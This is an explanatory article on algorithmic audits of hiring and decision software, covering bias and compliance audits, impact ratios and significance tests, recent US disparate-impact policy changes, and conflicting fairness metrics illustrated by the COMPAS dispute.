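# Algorithmic audits of AI decision systems: what bias audits and compliance audits examine and how their results are shared

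## What is an algorithmic audit?

An algorithmic audit examines software that makes or influences decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview or a loan, or who is investigated for fraud. The auditor compares the software, and often the organisation that runs it, with a stated standard, so that someone is held accountable for any shortfall. Most audits are either bias audits, which measure whether the system treats groups of people differently, or compliance audits, which check the system and the organisation against the requirements of a law, standard or policy.

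A US hiring case illustrates what an audit can check. iTutorGroup recruited people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*, a woman over 55 applied with her real birth date and the company's software automatically rejected her. The trade publication HR Dive reported that she reapplied about a day later, changing only her birth date to a more recent one, and was offered an interview. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces US law against job discrimination, sued in May 2022, alleging that iTutorGroup had programmed the software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. When iTutorGroup settled for $365,000, the EEOC (2023) said the company had rejected more than 200 qualified applicants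 because of their age. iTutorGroup denied the allegations.

The woman's second application changed only the birth date, so the birth date explains the different answer. But she could not learn from one pair of applications where the cut-off lay, whether men faced a different one, how many other people it had caught, or whether anyone had set it on purpose. To find that out, an outsider would need the other applications and their outcomes, and preferably the software's settings. Whether the rule was lawful is a separate question, which depended partly on facts unrelated to software. According to the court docket reproduced by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the two sides planned to spend the first phase of evidence-gathering on whether the tutors were employees or independent contractors.

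### The system and the people around it

An AI decision system is software that scores, ranks, recommends or decides about people, alone or with a human. The term deliberately includes software that may not strictly be AI. The law firm Seyfarth pointed out that the press had described the iTutorGroup lawsuit as an AI case, although the complaint alleged only a simple date-of-birth rule. The distinction matters less to an auditor, because a fixed rule and a model trained on past data can both shut out older applicants, though the fixed rule is easier to find.

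The vendor is the company that builds or sells the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it on people. In the EEOC's account, iTutorGroup set its own rule, so there was only one company to question. Usually at least two are involved, and they may disagree about which of them made the decision. Workday, which says more than 11,500 organisations use its software, is defending a US lawsuit from job applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. In November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company told the court that it "made none of the decisions they challenge" and that each customer switches on and configures the disputed features.

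The auditor is whoever does the examining, though the terminology is inconsistent. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), a survey that covers 341 academic audit studies, defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, with accountability as its purpose. The target must be a real, named system or a widely used stand-in for one, so a study of a toy model that the researchers trained themselves does not qualify. The result must also bear on a consequential judgement about the technology, which excludes many academic papers on fairness in the abstract.

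"Independent" is the weakest of the conditions. Birhane and colleagues require only that the auditors be operationally separate from the team that engineered the system, so a separate team inside the same company qualifies. *Auditing algorithms*, from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four UK regulators work together, uses "audit" more broadly for any assessment of an algorithmic system, including one by an internal assurance team. There is a practical case for including internal teams, since staff can see the code and the training data and can get a fault fixed before launch.

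Other writers use the word only for audits done by outsiders. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023), from a UK research body, describes algorithmic audits as a form of external scrutiny. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) includes internal audits but reports that the public and other outsiders do not find them credible, partly because the results rarely leave the company. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* finds no settled meaning, and warns that an "audit" referred to in a law could be anything from a self-assessment to a rigorous independent review. The wide definition is more useful for describing what people do, but it also means that "this system has passed an audit" conveys very little unless the reader knows who did the audit and what criteria they used.

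### Bias audits and compliance audits

In 2021 the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit complained in *The need for effective AI assurance* that people working on AI were using "audit" for both bias audits and compliance audits, two activities "that are quite different in practice". The table compares them with two similar exercises, the impact assessment and the performance test.

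| | Question | Evidence | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit | Does the system treat groups of people differently? | Inputs and outputs: real decisions sorted by group, or test cases that the auditor makes up | Numbers, such as the share of each group that gets through |
| Compliance audit | Do the system and the organisation meet each requirement? | Policies, contracts, logs, interviews, sometimes tests | A verdict on each requirement, often with recommendations |
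| Impact assessment | What might the system do to people? | Plans, forecasts, consultation | Expected harms and proposed safeguards |
| Performance test | Does the system reach a set technical level? | Test data and a benchmark | A score |

A bias auditor examining iTutorGroup would have grouped past applicants by age and sex and compared their rejection rates. If the EEOC was right, the auditor would have found no acceptances among women 55 or older or men 60 or older. A compliance auditor would have started from the law and asked who approved the age cutoffs and why the application form requested a birth date. The settlement contains terms that a compliance auditor could check. For instance, it bars the company from asking for a date of birth before a job offer, which anyone can verify from the application form without calculating anything.

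A bias audit measures how outcomes differ between groups, which doesn't establish whether the law permits the difference, and a compliance audit can find the paperwork in order without examining who gets rejected. The two overlap when a law requires a bias audit, as New York City's Local Law 144 does annually for hiring tools. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, found that few of the resources for evaluating AI address both the process of building a system and the outcomes it produces.

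An impact assessment is mostly meant to anticipate a system's effects, whereas an audit verifies them. The organisation that plans to use the system often writes the assessment, sometimes with outside advisers. The *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, a guide from the UK's technology ministry (DSIT), lists impact assessments for use from the first scoping of a project onwards. It lists bias audits only from the development stage, presumably because there are no outputs to examine before then, and compliance audits for the whole life of the system, including its retirement.

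A performance test checks whether a system does what its makers specified. The alleged iTutorGroup filter would have passed such a test because, according to the EEOC, it rejected the people it was designed to reject.

### Where the practice comes from

Compliance audits and bias audits have different origins. Compliance auditing grew out of checking financial statements for fraud and error, a practice that, as the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit notes, later spread to tax and data protection. Bias auditing comes from social science. Since the 1950s, according to *Auditing of AI* (2024), researchers have run field experiments that randomise a characteristic such as race and record how real employers or landlords respond. In the correspondence version, which *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023) calls a classic approach, researchers send employers fictional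 CVs that are identical except for one detail, such as the name. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) argues that the same design works when a matching algorithm takes the employer's place. The iTutorGroup applicant ran much the same experiment on her own. The first papers to audit algorithms appeared around 2013. Academics soon found that women saw fewer online advertisements for high-paying jobs, journalists at ProPublica reported racial bias in COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, and the Gender Shades study compared how well commercial face-analysis products worked on different groups. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) describes how field experiments on discrimination drifted away from the communities that suffer it and from their original aim of racial equity, and suggests that algorithmic auditors learn from this history.

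### The steps of an audit

Birhane and colleagues divide an audit into four stages and other writers count five, but the steps are much the same: scope, criteria, access to evidence, testing, findings, report and follow-up. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) describes an audit that included most of these steps. It examined Barcelona Activa, a city agency that matches job seekers with employers. The agency's analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, review the profiles and send the employer a shortlist.

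An audit's scope sets which system, which part of it and which harms the audit will cover. Galdón-Clavell's audit covered seven stages, from the arrival of a vacancy to the handover of the shortlist, so it examined the human analysts as well as the search software. The funding restricted the audit to bias and fairness, and it listed privacy and governance as possible risks without measuring them. Whether the system should exist at all nearly always falls outside the scope. In an earlier method for auditors, *Checklist for AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell (2023) concedes that an audit starts from an existing system and so does not prompt anyone to ask that question.

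An audit criterion is a requirement specific enough for evidence to show whether the system meets it. "Be fair" is too vague to be one. The Barcelona audit used the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Spanish and EU law contain no such number, so a result below 80% was a reason to look harder but could not by itself establish a breach. According to the DRCF, an audit without commonly agreed standards can offer advice but no assurance.

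What an audit can establish often depends on the evidence available to the auditor. Barcelona Activa's records contained about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from September 2017 to September 2022. Almost a quarter lacked the candidate's gender, and none included qualifications or work experience. The vendor withheld its matching and ranking logic from both the auditor and Barcelona Activa, which had been choosing candidates with a search engine it could not inspect. The audit could therefore show that a group did worse, but it had little means of determining whether the cause was the search engine or differences in the candidates' experience.

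Testing then compares the evidence with the criteria. Across all salary levels, men and women in Barcelona had nearly identical outcomes, but women reached the shortlist for mid-salary jobs at 79% of the top rate, just under the threshold. Galdón-Clavell also compared the pool of candidates with official labour statistics and found nobody aged 55 or over in the pipeline, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Selection rates could not have revealed this, because a group with no candidates has no selection rate.

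In the findings, auditors judge what the measurements mean and how far to trust them. Galdón-Clavell reports that non-binary candidates reached the shortlist at less than a third of the men's rate, but cautions that the data included only 285 of them. An audit can include testing and still omit this step. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines five audits of software that US forensic laboratories use to interpret DNA samples. Under the governing standard, laboratories were expected to restrict their use of the software wherever it had failed in testing. The audits avoided describing errors as failures and set no such restrictions, yet all five could still count as compliant.

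The audit report may go to the company's engineers, its lawyers, a regulator or the public, any of whom may act on it. People in the field told the DRCF that too little is sometimes done after an audit, particularly because people harmed by a system have no route to redress. The follow-up required by the iTutorGroup settlement is unusually firm. The EEOC is to monitor the company for at least five years, and if iTutorGroup ever hires in the United States again, it must notify and interview the applicants it allegedly turned away.

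### Who carries out an audit

*Outsider Oversight* (2022) calls an audit first-, second- or third-party, depending on who carries it out or commissions it. An organisation's own staff carry out a first-party, or internal, audit. A customer commissions a second-party audit, for example when a public body wants to check a product for bias before buying it. An outside body carries out a third-party audit, usually for a fee from the company it examines.

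Different authors use different labels for auditors. Birhane and colleagues call every auditor with a contract "internal", so a consultancy that a vendor hires is an internal auditor in their scheme and a third party in most others. Their distinction is based on who pays the auditor, and it separates auditors who have permission to examine a system from those who do not.

Regulators also conduct audits, sometimes with the company's agreement. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), carried out compliance audits of several providers of AI recruitment tools with their consent. The ICO (2024) announced that it had made almost 300 recommendations and that the companies had accepted all of them at least in part. The ICO's *AI in recruitment outcomes report* lists the issues the recommendations covered, such as whether a company explained its processing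 clearly, collected only the personal information it needed and had assessed privacy risks. Many regulators can also inspect a system as part of an investigation. Australia's competition authority did so with the hotel site Trivago and found that its ranking favoured hotels that paid higher commissions over those with the cheapest rates.

Some audits go ahead without the company's agreement. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal set up 100 automated accounts on TikTok and had them watch videos, to find out what the recommendation algorithm would infer about each one. According to *Outsider Oversight*, such work by journalists, academics and non-profit groups has been critical in exposing weaknesses, but does not conventionally count as auditing. Birhane and colleagues do count it, and it seems to fit their definition, since it has a target, expectations and plenty of independence. However, these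 auditors can see only what the system shows to any user, and the company may retaliate when they publish. The iTutorGroup applicant had similarly limited access, with only two applications and two replies as evidence, and it took a federal agency to find the other 200 people.

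## How does a bias audit measure differences between groups?

A bias auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, which is the number of people in the group who received the favourable outcome, such as an interview, divided by the number who applied. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest rate of any group to get its impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits*, a study by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues of the bias audits that New York City's hiring law requires, gives the example of software that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.8.

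The four-fifths rule, which the Barcelona audit borrowed, uses the same threshold. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978 to tell employers how they may use tests and other selection methods. The Guidelines' definitions, in the Code of Federal Regulations (1978), describe adverse impact as a "substantially different rate of selection" that works against a race, sex or ethnic group. Under the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally regard an impact ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, and generally do not regard a higher ratio as such evidence.

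The impact ratio depends heavily on which outcome the auditor counts. Suppose a filter passes 98% of one group and 96% of another. The impact ratio is 0.98, far above the threshold. But the filter rejects 2% of the first group and 4% of the second, so people in the second group are twice as likely to be turned away. Where a system rejects few people, as a fraud check on benefit claims might, the rejection rates describe the harm better. When a system selects very few people, a gap of one percentage point can produce a low ratio. For example, an employer that hires 2% of one group and 1% of another has an impact ratio of 0.5.

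### Ruling out chance

A large employer that selects 300 of 500 men and 90 of 200 women has the same selection rates, 60% and 45%, as a small one that selects 12 of 20 men and 9 of 20 women. Both have an impact ratio of 0.75, but if the small employer had selected one more woman, its ratio would have been 0.83 and it would have passed. A significance test measures how easily chance could produce a gap of the size observed.

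The usual choice is the two-sample z-test. The auditor first pools the groups, to estimate the selection rate that everyone would share if group membership made no difference:

p = (number selected in both groups) ÷ (number of applicants in both groups)

The auditor then divides the gap between the two selection rates, s₁ and s₂, by the amount that such a gap typically varies by chance, given the numbers of applicants n₁ and n₂:

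z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

For the large employer, p is 390/700, or 0.557, and the denominator is 0.042. Dividing the gap of 0.15 by 0.042 gives a z of about 3.6. For the small employer, p is 21/40, the denominator is 0.158, and z is about 0.95. By convention, a z of 1.96 or more in either direction is statistically significant, because chance alone would produce one only about 5% of the time. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the small employer's about a third of the time.

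| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large employer | 300 of 500 | 90 of 200 | 0.75 | 3.6 |
| Small employer | 12 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Lenient filter | 980 of 1,000 | 960 of 1,000 | 0.98 | 2.6 |

The impact ratio measures practical significance, or whether a gap is big enough to matter. Auditors also want a measure of statistical significance because each is misleading alone. An early statistical critique, *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, showed that the ratio by itself often flags fair procedures and clears unfair ones. False alarms are common with small groups. If an employer tossed a coin to decide whether to select each of 20 men and 20 women, the impact ratio would fall below the rule's 0.8 threshold about 46% of the time.

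When groups are very large, even a small difference can be statistically significant. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses four years of records from pymetrics, a vendor that scores job applicants on how they play online games. Overall, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of roughly 480,000 white applicants and 56.8% of roughly 100,000 Hispanic applicants. With groups that large, z is around 9, but the impact ratio is 0.97, which few people would call a substantial difference. Bommasani and colleagues therefore counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was also statistically significant.

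Under the Guidelines, a ratio above 0.8 can still amount to adverse impact if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". They don't reduce practical significance to one number, so someone who objected to the lenient filter could argue that doubling the rejection rate is practically significant.

### Systems that output a score

Many systems give each person a score and leave the decision to someone else, so the auditor has to decide what counts as selection. New York's law uses a scoring rate, which is the share of a group's members who score above the median of the whole sample. The impact ratio then compares scoring rates in the same way as selection rates. An auditor can calculate both without knowing what the employer does with the scores, which is useful if a vendor sells one tool to many customers.

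Employers rarely interview exactly half of their applicants, though. If 520 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers from the same applicants, and 140 of them are men, the selection rates are 14% for men and 6% for women, and the ratio is 0.43. A median comparison can miss this difference because two groups can have similar typical scores while one has far fewer members near the top. Gerchick and colleagues criticise New York's audits for relying on metrics that do not reflect how employers use the tools, and point to proposed alternatives that take better account of cut-offs.

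Auditors can solve this by using the real cut-off, if there is one. Bommasani and colleagues treated a pymetrics score above 0.5 as a recommendation, as the vendor does when it publishes results. But some of its customers split the recommended applicants into "recommend" and "highly recommend", and others sorted everyone into five tiers. An employer that interviewed only the top tier would have applied a much stricter cut-off than 0.5. Other recruiters may read down a ranked list until they have enough candidates, so the cut-off changes with every vacancy. When there is no single cut-off, an auditor can report the ratio at several plausible ones, which takes little extra work once the scores are available.

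### Combined groups, small groups and many tests

An audit that examines sex and race separately can miss discrimination against a group defined by both, such as Black women. Suppose that 100 people from each of four groups apply, and the software selects 30 Black women, 50 Black men, 50 white women and 30 white men. Women and men then have the same selection rate, 40%, and so do Black and white applicants. The impact ratios for sex and race are both 1.0, but the ratio for Black women compared with Black men or white women is 0.6. New York's law therefore requires figures for combinations of race and sex as well as for each alone.

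The drawback of subdividing is that each group has fewer people. In this example, the gap between 30% and 50% gives a z of 2.9 with 100 people in each group. With 20 in each, the same percentages give 1.3, and the auditor could not rule out chance. The formula also becomes unreliable with very small numbers, so statisticians often switch to an exact test, which considers every way the selections could have been distributed between the groups. A tiny group can also distort the results for everyone else. If three people from one group apply and all three succeed, that group's selection rate is 100%, and the auditor measures every other group against it. Auditors therefore commonly set a minimum size. Bommasani and colleagues analysed only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race.

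More groups and more jobs also mean more tests. An auditor who runs 100 significance tests at the 5% level on a system that treats all groups equally should expect about five false alarms. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the results the auditor reports, usually to 5%. The auditor first ranks the tests' p-values from smallest to largest. Each p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. The auditor then compares each p-value with a limit equal to 5% multiplied by its rank and divided by the number of tests, finds the last p-value within its limit, and keeps that result and all those ranked before it.

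With five tests, for instance, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. If the p-values are 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.20, the first three results remain significant. The fourth would have been significant by itself, but 0.045 exceeds its limit of 0.04.

The correction considerably reduced the adverse impact found in the pymetrics results. Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, since pooling jobs can hide a disparity in one of them. Of 772 positions, 17.6% showed adverse impact on Black applicants before the correction and 10.6% after it. For Hispanic applicants, the share fell from 6.1% of 748 positions to 0.8%. Most of the findings for Black applicants therefore remained, but nearly all of those for Hispanic applicants were too weak to distinguish from chance. A stricter test also misses more real disparities, so auditors should publish both sets of figures.

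### Where the group labels come from

For all of these calculations, the auditor must know which group each person belongs to. The most direct way to find out is to ask. People's own answers about their race and sex are more accurate than guesses, but many people decline to answer, and many employers never ask. In the pymetrics data, race was missing for about 60% of applicants and gender for 52%, partly because each employer decided whether pymetrics could collect the information. If the people who answer differ from those who do not, the impact ratio will be wrong, and the auditor cannot tell by how much from the answers alone. Gerchick and colleagues show that missing labels could conceal violations of the four-fifths rule in many of New York's audits.

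The auditor can instead infer race from names and addresses. A common method takes the racial mix of people with a given surname and adjusts it for where the person lives:

P(group | surname, address) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(address | group)

Suppose that 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, and that a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The weights are 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the applicant has a two-in-three chance of being Black. The method assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each racial group. It can work fairly well for large groups even when it is wrong about many individuals.

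Such mistakes tend to make a system look fairer than it is. Take two groups of equal size with true selection rates of 60% and 45%, and suppose the method puts a random 20% of each group into the other. The measured rates become 57% and 48%, and the impact ratio rises from a failing 0.75 to a passing 0.84. If the errors are not random, the ratio can move in either direction. For example, people who live in neighbourhoods where few others share their race are more likely to be mislabelled, and they may also have different qualifications from others of their race.

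An auditor with no usable records can run the system on test data, which come from outside the employer's own use of the tool. These data may have complete labels, but the people in them may be quite unlike the employer's applicants. An auditor could also manipulate the results by trying various datasets or models and reporting the one with the best figures, a concern Gerchick and colleagues describe as "discrimination-hacking". Readers can guard against this only if the audit report explains where the test data came from and why the auditor chose them.

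### What a low ratio means in US law

The EEOC has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick and colleagues note, so an impact ratio below 0.8 isn't a finding of discrimination. But according to Raghavan and Kim in the *Georgetown Law Technology Review*, many computer scientists and practitioners who try to make models fair refer to the rule as a measure of legal compliance.

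The legal test for discrimination has more steps. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that this covers disparate impact, where a rule that applies equally to everyone excludes one group more than another without good reason. Duke Power had required either a high-school diploma or a pass in an intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements excluded Black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants, and neither had much to do with doing the jobs well. Congress added disparate impact to the statute in 1991. A primer from the National Women's Law Center, NWLC (2026), sets out the test. The worker must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and consistent with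 business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying another practice that would meet the employer's needs with less harm.

A bias audit therefore provides evidence for the first step but little for the others. A warehouse's lifting test could have an impact ratio of 0.5 and be lawful if the job requires heavy lifting and no less discriminatory test would work, and a system with a ratio of 0.95 could break the law if it deliberately rejected one person because of race. Earlier EEOC guidance applied Title VII to algorithmic hiring tools as it did to older selection methods.

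### The change in federal policy since 2025

The federal government has since turned against disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump told the EEOC and other agencies, in Executive Order 14281, to give such cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026). The order's stated reason, quoted in the law firm Reed Smith's *DOJ shifts stance on disparate impact*, was that the doctrine creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination wherever outcomes differ. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules on federally funded programmes.

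On 9 June 2026 lawyers in the department's Office of Legal Counsel went further and concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. Their memo, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), had been requested by the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas. Their central argument is that employers who are liable for unequal results have a strong incentive to make decisions by race to avoid them. They cite the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court found that discarding the results was discriminatory. The lawyers also complain that justifying a test under the Guidelines is extremely burdensome, with 34 "essential" items of documentation for one type of study alone.

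Part of the Office of Legal Counsel's argument applies directly to bias audits. The Office says that an employer often cannot know whether a practice has an adverse impact without running a study, and that virtually every practice has some adverse impact on some group. In its view, the Guidelines therefore bring race into the assessment of nearly everything an employer does.

The memo does not abolish disparate impact, but interprets it as a way of detecting probable intentional discrimination, subject to three limits:

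- The employer need only show that the practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests and background checks are presumed to be related to the job.
- The worker must prove that the specific practice caused the gap.
- The worker must identify an alternative that is equally effective, taking cost into account, and has less impact.

Statistics can still be used as evidence of intent. Under this reading, most hiring software would probably be safe, because a vendor can nearly always suggest a plausible connection between its scores and the job. Causation is easier to prove with a good bias audit, which isolates one tool and one job, than in a claim based on the make-up of a whole workforce. The memo does not address age discrimination, so it would not have changed the iTutorGroup case.

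*Griggs* fits this interpretation poorly. The trial court had found no discriminatory intent at Duke Power, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company, reasoning that good intentions do not excuse a practice with discriminatory effects. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a test on the day Title VII took effect. That may be true, but the Court did not give that reason. The low bar for business necessity is also hard to reconcile with the 1991 statute, in which Congress made the employer prove necessity after the Supreme Court had tried to lighten that burden.

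Opponents also object on practical grounds. Former agency leaders called the memo a risk to employers, according to the title of Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). The memo is "neither a judicial finding nor a legislative change" (Epstein Becker Green, *The Death of Disparate Impact*), so rejected applicants can still sue (Zheliabovskii, *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, 2026). An employer that stops checking its software for disparities might first learn of one from a plaintiff's expert, but an employer that keeps checking and then adjusts the software to help a particular group might face a claim of intentional discrimination. The memo complicates the decision whether to keep testing, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

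Lawyers disagree about whom the memo binds. Epstein Becker Green says it binds only the EEOC, which requested it, while National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says it binds all federal agencies. At least one other agency, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), has followed the memo by removing the Guidelines from its rules on federal hiring. In October 2026 the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal record (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). It has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind the Guidelines themselves, which contain the official text of the four-fifths rule, for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

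Auditors may also have less data on applicants' race and sex. In June 2026 the White House's regulatory office extended the Guidelines' record-keeping requirements to June 2029, and DirectEmployers (2026) advised federal contractors to treat their duty to collect applicants' race and sex as fully in effect. But *The Big Ten*, by the law firm Constangy, lists a proposal to end those requirements among the EEOC's plans. On 8 December the commission voted 2–1 to stop collecting large companies' annual figures on the race and sex of their workers, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026). Auditors of hiring software don't depend on those figures, which cover employees and not applicants, although New York's law uses the same categories. The city's requirement to publish impact ratios is local law and sets no minimum ratio, so it would still apply without the federal four-fifths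 rule.

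## Why do fairness metrics disagree, and how is one chosen?

The impact ratio compares how often a system selects people from each group, regardless of whether it selects the right people. Many other fairness metrics also use what was actually true of each person, such as whether a defendant later reoffended or a benefit claim contained an error. The same system can be fair by one of these metrics and unfair by another, and better engineering often cannot resolve the conflict.

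Suppose a city uses software to choose which benefit claims to investigate, and later learns which claims contained a serious error. The table below, which statisticians call a confusion matrix, covers 100 claimants from each of two groups.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, faulty claim | 35 (true positives) | 15 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Group A, correct claim | 15 (false positives) | 35 (true negatives) | 50 |
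| Group B, faulty claim | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Group B, correct claim | 9 | 61 | 70 |

Most of the metrics in dispute come from four rates:

- The base rate, p, is the share of a group whose claims are faulty. It is 50% in group A and 30% in group B.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people with correct claims whom the software flags anyway. It is 15 out of 50, or 30%, in group A and 9 out of 70, or 13%, in group B.
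- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with faulty claims whom the software misses, which is 30% in both groups.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people whose claims really are faulty, which is 70% in both groups.

The software treats the groups alike when judged by PPV, but an innocent claimant in group A is more than twice as likely as one in group B to be investigated.

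### Five definitions of fairness

In the next table, TP, FP, TN and FN stand for the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives in a group.

| Metric | What must be equal across groups | Complaint it addresses | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | (TP + FP) ÷ everyone in the group | "The system picks out my group more often" | 50% and 30%: fails |
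| Equal opportunity | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | "It overlooks more of the deserving people in my group" | 70% and 70%: passes |
| Equalized odds | TP ÷ (TP + FN) and also FP ÷ (FP + TN) | "It makes more mistakes about my group" | 30% and 13% on the second: fails |
| Predictive parity | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | "Its flags are less reliable for my group" | 70% and 70%: passes |
| Calibration | Of the people with score s, the share who have the predicted property, for every s | "The same score means something different for my group" | Requires scores |

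The four-fifths rule is a relaxed form of demographic parity because it allows some difference in selection rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender could satisfy it by approving qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another, as long as the approval rates matched. Second, if the groups repay at different rates, a lender that predicted every repayment correctly would violate it. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers demographic parity well suited to employment and university admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime.

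Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity as replacements, partly because a perfect predictor always satisfies both. They had in mind decisions where selection is a benefit, such as getting a loan. Among people who would repay, the same share in each group should get one. In a fraud check, selection is a burden and the people who deserve the good outcome are those with correct claims, so the equivalent comparison is between false positive rates, the share of people with correct claims in each group who are wrongly flagged.

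Calibration applies to the score itself, before anyone sets a cut-off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that without calibration, an official has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. Suppose every flagged claimant has a risk score of either 60% or 90%, and both scores are accurate for both groups. If half of the flagged claimants in group A have the higher score, but only a quarter of those in group B do, the PPV is 75% for group A and 67.5% for group B.

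### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known disagreement between these metrics concerns COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. It treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reported that COMPAS had given a medium or high score to 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not. COMPAS made the opposite error more often for white defendants, rating 48% of those who reoffended as low risk, compared with 28% of Black reoffenders. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

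Northpointe, the vendor, "unequivocally rejects" that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It looked at how reliable the scores were. Among defendants with a medium or high score in ProPublica's own data, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so the score was about equally reliable for both groups.

Both calculations are correct, and both can be done from the same table of defendants. ProPublica counted how many of the people who did not reoffend had a medium or high score, while Northpointe, the vendor, counted how many of the people with such a score reoffended. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* acknowledges that Northpointe was describing predictive values, whereas ProPublica had reported error rates.

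ProPublica also argued that Black defendants received higher scores than otherwise similar white defendants. Chouldechova's analysis partly supports this. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) later reported a problem with ProPublica's two-year data, so the exact percentages are open to question, but the conflict between the two metrics doesn't depend on them.

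### Why the metrics conflict

Chouldechova showed that whenever base rates differ, a tool with equal predictive values must have unequal error rates. The proof needs only the definitions above. In a group of N people, p × N have the property that the system predicts, and the system catches a share 1 − FNR of them:

true positives = p × (1 − FNR) × N

Of the people it flags, a share PPV are true positives and the rest are false positives. There are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive:

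false positives = p × (1 − FNR) × N × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The false positive rate is this number divided by the number of people without the property, which is (1 − p) × N. The N cancels out:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group A in the benefits example, this gives 0.5/0.5 × 0.3/0.7 × 0.7, or 30%. For group B, it gives 0.3/0.7 × 0.3/0.7 × 0.7, or about 13%. PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, so the gap comes entirely from the base rates. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

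The designer can choose which rate will be unequal. If the city wanted group A's false positive rate to match group B's 13% while keeping the PPV at 70%, the software would have to miss 35 of group A's 50 faulty claims instead of 15. The city could instead accept unequal PPVs and set the false positive rate at 20% and the false negative rate at 30% in both groups. Then 78% of flagged claims in group A would be faulty, but only 60% in group B.

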